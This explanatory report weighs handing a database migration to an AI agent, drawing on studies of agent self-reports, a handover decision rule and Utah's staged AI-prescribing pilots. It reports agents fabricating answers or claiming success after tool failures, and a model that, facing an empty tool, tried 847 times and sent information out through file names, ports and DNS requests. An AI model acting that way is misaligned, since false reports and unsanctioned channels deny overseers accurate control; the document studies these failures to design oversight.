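| A response cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |

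The model reported failures honestly whenever the tool returned an error, but was least reliable when other content appeared in place of the answer.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) seems to contradict the last row, but its tests truncated results differently. The truncated results still looked complete, and they were the worst kind of fault tested, with agents confidently giving a wrong answer in 38.3% of those runs. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, so the gap was obvious. A half-finished list of orders is therefore probably more dangerous to the migration than an empty one.

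*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may see a tool fail with an explicit error and still claim success in its final report. Its benchmark starts after the failure has happened and tests only the report. A structured policy for reporting evidence was associated with far fewer unsupported claims.

Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of the 688 test items, 92 improved and one got worse. The status line was accurate at least 99.7% of the time, so ordinary software can search for "FAILED" and stop the agent.

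This is the most useful self-report among these studies, but it succeeds under favourable conditions. The evidence is in the text, and the model has to answer a narrow question about it, with tool failure as a permitted answer. Kraishan's instruction to check results did not require the model to state whether a tool had failed, and the faults it was meant to catch were harder to see. The shop's harness could require a status line after every database query. Every tool in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark failed, so the engineers should also test the status line with working tools and count the false alarms.

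### Reports of lost context

Researchers do not seem to have run a comparable study in which they remove part of an agent's history and score whether the agent reports the loss. The empty and truncated tool results are the nearest evidence, but they probably make the task look too easy, because the agent can see in its context that a result is empty. When Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning in 2026, the remaining history could still look like a normal session.

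Users noticed forgetfulness and repetition, but they remembered what had happened earlier in the session, while the agent had only the shortened history. Asking the agent whether anything is missing is therefore a poor test. The engineers could instead ask it for a particular decision from the afternoon, such as which order records to leave out, and compare the answer with their notes.

### Unprompted remarks about malfunction

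Models sometimes comment on a malfunction without being asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a case from training. While calculating the area of a triangle, the model repeatedly worked out the correct answer, 24, and then wrote 48. It remarked, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later blamed a demon for the error.

Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". In this case the training data contained a wrong answer, so the model had earned a higher reward for answering 48 than 24. Anthropic analyzed the activations and found that a feature promoting "48" was already active while the model was reading the problem.

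The model correctly reported that its output conflicted with its calculation, although its explanation was nonsense. It still gave the wrong final answer, 48. An engineer could have found the conflict by reading the reasoning, even without the model's remark, but not from the final answer alone. Anthropic didn't observe this kind of distressed behaviour when it tried the model in ordinary use.

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview estimates that answer thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of that model's training transcripts. Thrashing also affected things such as variable names in code, so the card revises the earlier explanation to say that memorised sequences in general may cause it, not just wrong answers in the training data. The model usually recovered, but it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer.

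Anthropic defines thrashing partly by the model's visible awareness of the problem, so the 0.01% doesn't measure how often the model notices its mistakes. If the model had written 48 once and moved on, the case wouldn't have counted. These examples show that the model sometimes reports malfunctions unprompted, but not how many malfunctions go unreported.

The Mythos Preview card also describes a session in which the tool for running commands returned no output. The model had a simple question to answer and tried 847 times to get a result. It tried to pass information out through file names, network ports and requests to the internet's address system. It wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate" and drafted an apology for being unable to answer.

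The model had clearly detected that something was wrong, but it kept going. On the shop's live system, improvised network connections could have done more harm than the broken tool, and nobody would have read the comments before morning. A harness rule that stopped the agent after ten consecutive empty results would have ended the session 837 attempts earlier.

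## Deciding on the handover and how long a pass lasts

By eleven, the online shop's engineers will have the results of several checks and must either hand the migration over to the agent or wait. The right choice depends on how likely the agent is to be degraded and how much damage a failed migration would do.

### The decision rule

Let B be the gain from a successful migration tonight, compared with waiting, and L the loss from a failed one. Let q be the probability that the agent is in a degraded state. In the simplest case, a sound agent always succeeds and a degraded one always fails. Handing over then gains B with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, so its average value is:

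(1 − q) × B − q × L

Waiting has a value of zero, so the engineers should hand over if (1 − q) × B is greater than q × L. Rearranging gives:

q < B / (B + L)

If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, the limit is 50%. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, the limit is 1/101, or about 1%. A ratio that high is plausible for the shop because waiting usually means migrating tomorrow instead. B is then only the value of finishing a day earlier, while L could include losing months of order records.

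In practice, a sound agent sometimes fails and a degraded one often succeeds, so q should be the overall probability of a failed migration, which can exceed the limit even if the agent is certainly sound. The shop's agent succeeded at 90% of its tasks in the original evaluation. With a limit of 1%, the engineers can hand over the migration only if nearly all the agent's failures do little damage, such as stopping halfway with the old database intact. The rule also works with averages, so a shop that couldn't survive the loss should set L higher than the amount of money it would lose.

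### What a pass changes

Suppose 2% of agents are degraded at handover, and the engineers' check has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 nights.

| | Degraded agents | Sound agents | Share degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Check passes | 4 | 931 | 0.4% |
| Check fails | 16 | 49 | 25% |

The engineers shouldn't hand over without a check, because the 2% probability of failure exceeds the 1% limit. A pass lowers the probability to 0.4%, which permits the handover. Handing over every night would lose 1,020 times B in total, because the 980 successes would gain B each and the 20 failures would lose 100 times B each. Handing over only after a pass would gain 531 times B.

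The same check can be useless for another job. Its value depends on whether the result could change the decision.

| Loss compared with gain | Without a check | After a pass | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 times | Hand over | Hand over | Hand over |
| 3 to 49 times | Hand over | Hand over | Wait |
| 49 to 233 times | Wait | Hand over | Wait |
| More than 233 times | Wait | Wait | Wait |

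Renaming archived files probably belongs in the top row, because anyone can rename them back. If the migration is in the bottom row, the engineers need to improve the check or reduce the potential loss. Restoring the backup once on the test server could do more to make a handover acceptable than another hour of testing the agent.

The 2% is the least certain number. If the engineers took it from 2 degraded agents in 100 past handovers, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. With a hundredfold loss, a pass is enough only if the share is below about 4.5%, so they should repeat the calculation with a pessimistic figure.

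The hit rate also depends on how much the fault lowers the agent's success rate, so passing the 20 rehearsal tasks is good evidence only against a large decline. If a degraded agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 70%, the tasks have a hit rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 4.3%, close to the rates in this example. If it has fallen only to 87%, the same test flags 11% of degraded agents, and a pass lowers the probability that the agent is degraded from 2% to 1.9%.

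### A self-report no better than chance

Suppose the engineers replace the check with a question to the model, "Is anything wrong with you?", and it answers "no" half the time whatever its condition. Over 1,000 nights, 10 of the 20 degraded agents and 490 of the 980 sound ones answer "no". Of those 500 agents, 2% are degraded, the same share as among all 1,000. If the model always answers "no", 20 of the 1,000 agents that give that answer are degraded, which is also 2%.

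This happens whenever the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, as it nearly did in Ferrara's tests of two small models. Asking ten times doesn't help. Engineers who treated the "no" as if it were a pass from the better check would believe the probability was 0.4% and hand over, losing slightly more than B per night on average.

### Why two passes may count as one

If an agent passes two checks with the same rates, the calculation can be applied twice only if the checks make their errors independently. In that case, the first check misses 4 of the 20 degraded agents, and the second would miss 20% of those, or 0.8. About 884 sound agents would pass both, so the probability that an agent that passed both is degraded would fall to 0.09%.

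That is correct only if the second check catches the agents the first one missed as reliably as it catches degraded agents in general. If both checks miss the same faults, all 4 agents pass again and the probability stays at about 0.4%. Suppose a failed migration would do a thousand times as much harm as a successful one would do good, so the limit is 0.1%. Engineers who assumed the checks were independent would hand over control, even though the true probability was four times the limit.

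The shop's checks could easily miss the same fault. With sticky routing, a known-answer question and 20 rehearsals in new sessions can all reach working servers while the agent's own session stays on a faulty one. The engineers need to know how often the second check catches degraded agents that passed the first, and they can measure this only by running both checks on the same faulty sessions.

Models also make the same errors when they forecast success. When the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed beforehand on whether they would succeed at a coding task, they were usually wrong. After the researchers told them to look for bugs in the finished patch, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks. They were right on 38% of those, which was better but still too low for agreement to justify confidence.

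False alarms also add up. If four independent checks each have a 5% false-alarm rate and any alarm stops the handover, they will stop a sound agent on 19% of nights.

### An order for the checks

Starting with the checks that take the least work can save effort, because their results may make the more demanding checks unnecessary. If the engineers run every check anyway, the order doesn't affect what they learn.

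The start-up checks should come first. They take seconds, and a wrong password would make the agent fail its rehearsals for a reason unrelated to its ability. Any failure or "unknown" should stop the process until someone repairs the fault.

The statistical alarm for changes in the model's answers comes next, because its result determines whether the agent does the usual 20 rehearsals or more.

If the agent passes its rehearsals, it should do a limited trial on real data, such as converting 200 orders into the new table at ten o'clock while the old table stays in use. It should run the trial in the same session it will use overnight, so that the trial tests that session's server, password and history. The trial also has its own B and L. If the engineers can undo it by deleting the new table, a failure may lose no more than a success gains, which puts the limit at 50%. They can therefore start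 the trial on evidence far too weak for the full migration.

### Admissions of trouble and assurances of health

A cautious policy would stop a handover if the agent reported a fault, but would never authorise one just because the agent reported no fault. Lindsey's results for Claude Opus 4.1, with a hit rate of about 20% and no false alarms, show why this could make sense. If the model reported real faults at the same rates, a report of no fault would lower the probability of a degraded state only from 2% to 1.6%, which is still above the limit. A reported fault would be strong evidence of a degraded state, since sound agents would rarely report one.

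The reason is the low hit rate, whether or not the model is honest. Success forecasts have a similar weakness. Kaddour and colleagues found that 62% of forecasts for tasks the agent failed put the chance of success at 70% or higher, so a high forecast is a poor reason to hand over control. Only 11% of forecasts for tasks it succeeded at were below 30%.

But an admission should stop a handover only if degraded agents make it much more often than sound ones. The next table shows what happens to the 935 agents that passed the earlier check, 4 of them degraded, if any admission cancels the migration. The rates come from experiments with altered activations. The calculation assumes that they also hold for real faults and that the self-report and the check fail independently, which favors the self-report.

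| Self-report | Admits trouble when degraded | Admits trouble when sound | Probability of a degraded state after an admission | Effect over 1,000 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked about injected thoughts | 20% | At most about 3% | At least 2.8% | Gain of at least 52 × B |
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked about "anything unusual" | 42% | 20% | 0.9% | Loss of 18 × B |
| Mistral-7B, asked about a change | 94.9% | 89.5% | 0.5% | Loss of 454 × B |

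With the vaguer question, cancelling would be a slight mistake. The agent has already passed a good check, and the admission raises the probability of a failed migration only to 0.9%, which is below the limit. Over 1,000 nights, the engineers would avoid fewer than two failed migrations and cancel 186 that would have succeeded.

They could instead respond to an admission by repeating the rehearsals. This would clear about 95% of the sound agents and take less than an hour of the engineers' time. A repeat is less useful if both rounds miss the same problems.

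Specific admissions are the most valuable because the harness can test them. If the agent reports that the backup server rejected its login, the harness can try the login itself, whereas a report that "everything is working" gives it nothing specific to test. The status line that Sethi and colleagues required after each tool call is useful for the same reason.

Engineers can also be cautious by taking the lower of two forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues did this with a forecast made before the work and a review made after it. Compared with using the review alone, this reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of this improvement is automatic, because lowering overconfident forecasts by any method improves their calibration. Looking for bugs worked better than taking the lower forecast.

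### How long a pass lasts

A pass describes the agent's condition at the time of the test. Suppose hidden faults begin at a rate of 0.1% an hour. An agent known to be sound 20 hours ago would then have the 2% probability of degradation used above. After a pass at eleven, the probability would start at 0.4%, reach the 1% limit at about five, and rise to 1.2% by the end of the migration at seven. The engineers could shorten the job, make failure less harmful, or program the harness to repeat the checks at three and stop the agent if it fails.

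In practice, the parts of the agent change at very different rates. Chauvin and colleagues found about one suspected change per model service every 14 months, or a less than 0.1% chance in an eight-hour night. Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day. If those releases come at random times and the shop's harness updates itself, the chance of at least one update during the night is about 50%. The engineers can remove most of that risk by switching off automatic updates. The context is certain to change as the agent works.

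A fixed expiry time is therefore a poor substitute for watching for particular events.

| Event | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update or switch to another model | Competence and condition | The original evaluation, then all the checks |
| Harness update | Settings, instructions and handling of the session history | Start-up checks and rehearsals |
| Compaction | The agent's record of its instructions and decisions | Questions about specific decisions, scored against the engineers' notes |
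| Resumption after idling | Session history, passwords and age of the data | Session-history and tool checks |
| New tools or permissions | Which actions the agent chooses, and how much damage it can do | Tool checks and rehearsals that use the new tools |
| Change of task | Whether the old evaluation is relevant | An evaluation on the new kind of task |

The harness can detect most of these events and pause the agent before its next write to the database. It can't detect a fault that starts on the vendor's servers, so it also needs a timer. Everyone will be asleep if a check fails at three in the morning, so the engineers must decide in advance what happens next. The safest rule is probably to stop the agent and leave the old database in service.

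### Reliability over a long session

Huo and colleagues warn that long sessions strain an agent's reasoning. They note that resolving one software issue often takes more than 40 steps, and that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens. OpenAI found that Codex got worse with repeated compaction. Neither source gives a rate of decline, so the shop can't use them to calculate how many hours a pass should last.

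Long jobs fail more often even if the agent doesn't get worse as it works. If each step has a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, the chance of completing 40 steps is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. For 200 steps it is 13%. To complete 200 steps with 99% reliability, an agent can make only about one fatal mistake in 20,000 steps. Engineers should therefore check for deterioration by comparing the rate of mistakes per step early and late in their own logged sessions, because a lower success rate on longer jobs doesn't show it.

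Asking for new forecasts during the work is an unreliable way to renew a pass. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the AUROC of forecasts for GPT-5.2-Codex stayed near 0.5 throughout. Between the one-quarter and three-quarter points of the work, it fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5 and rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Even a perfect check of the agent's condition could miss a mistake the agent has already made. Huo and colleagues point out that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. If the agent misread a column at midnight, it could pass every test at 3 a.m. and keep copying the wrong values. The repeat check should therefore also compare a sample of the new records with the old ones.

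### Staged handover in Utah

A Utah pilot that began in October 2026 reduces supervision in stages. In the pilot, Nolla Health uses an AI system to prescribe acne treatments to adults who haven't seen a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't cover severe acne.

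For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 400, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. From the 501st patient on, physicians review only a sample of cases.

Accounts of the details differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, describes two physicians, reviews at least weekly, and a monthly sample of 10%, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. With a monthly sample instead of a weekly one, a new fault could affect patients for up to four times as long before anyone looked.

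According to ABC News, the company must spend at least four weeks in the first stage and at least eight in the second. Each move to the next stage also requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and specifies that the state isn't endorsing the product. All parties must sign any change to the safety protocol. The company must also run integrity checks, a form of self-diagnostic, on its software where applicable.

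In Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions, physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Checking each class separately fits the principle that a change of task needs new evidence, since a good record with one class of drug may not carry over to another. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

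Reviewing a prescription afterwards is much weaker than approving it beforehand, because it can prevent only later mistakes. A draft Utah law of 24 November 2026 makes the same distinction. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" under the draft must happen before the output reaches the patient. Neither checking a sample nor review by a clinician with too little time or information counts. The second and third stages of the acne pilot would therefore lack meaningful review. The draft would allow such systems only under a special agreement with the state, which Nolla Health already has.

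### What 100 clean cases show

A hundred cases without an error are enough to rule out a very bad system. A system that made mistakes in 5% of cases would have a 0.6% chance of completing 100 without one. By the rule of three, 100 cases without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%.

A system that causes rare but serious harm could easily meet the first stage's requirement of no serious adverse events by luck. If one prescription in 1,000 caused a serious reaction, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none in 500.

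The 95% agreement target is also a noisy test with only 100 cases. Assuming one prescription per patient, a system whose true agreement rate is 90% would reach the target about 6% of the time, and one whose true rate is 96% would miss it about 21% of the time. Nolla Health reports agreement of more than 96% in earlier cases, so its system could well be delayed by chance. Agreement is informative only if physicians examine each case properly, because a reviewer who approves everything would give any system 100% agreement.

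The engineers can use the decision rule to judge whether this is enough evidence. If the harm from a bad acne prescription is ten times the benefit of a good one, the limit is 9%, and 100 clean cases are more than enough. For a job where the harm is a hundred times the benefit, the limit is 1% and the engineers would need about 300.

The early cases must also resemble the later ones. Results from the first 100 patients can't show how the system treats a skin condition that none of them had, or how it will perform after a model update. They are better evidence of the system's competence than of its condition on a particular day the following year. The requirements ABC News lists for moving to the next stage don't include a return to full approval after a model update, which would be a sensible addition.

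A sample can also miss faults. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a fault causes errors in 10 of them. A random 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all 10.

The shop could stage its migration in the same way. Engineers might inspect the first 100 converted orders themselves, let a separate script compare the next 400 with the originals, and then check only a sample of the rest. But one script converts all the orders, so its mistakes aren't independent. A hundred ordinary orders may all be correct even though the script mishandles every refund. The engineers would learn more from checking ten orders of each of ten kinds than from checking the 100 most recent.

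### Deployment checklists

The checklist by Huo and colleagues covers much that a staged rollout does not specify. Before deployment, an organisation should record everything the agent does, identify likely failures in its own field, set acceptance criteria and set up a way to undo the agent's work. Early in deployment, it should set alerts for repeated failed steps and unusual sequences of tool calls, and link users' complaints to the relevant session records. Later, it should report both the pass rate and how thoroughly it has tested different kinds of failure.

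Utah's pilot is stricter than the checklist, which leaves the thresholds to the organisation. The pilot has numerical targets and minimum periods, and an outside authority must approve each step. The shop needs both the pilot's fixed targets and the checklist's provision for undoing mistakes.

Both approaches give little attention to which version of a system is running. Nonalgorithmic reports that Utah's draft law would require hospitals to record the version of each AI tool in use, along with which patients it serves, who may overrule it and who must be told when it fails. Without a record of the version, nobody can tell whether last month's error-free cases came from the current system.

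Following some of the checklist's advice could end a pass. Huo and colleagues suggest that an organisation use lessons from past sessions to update the agent's system prompt, memory or tools, and then confirm that it does better on similar tasks. Such an update may well improve the agent, but the shop should make it before the rehearsals at nine, not between the last check and the handover. Huo and colleagues also recommend letting a failing agent reflect and retry before anyone intervenes, which is reasonable while it is working on a copy of the database. On the live database, the harness should first restore the last known good state, because the retry could otherwise start from half-converted records.
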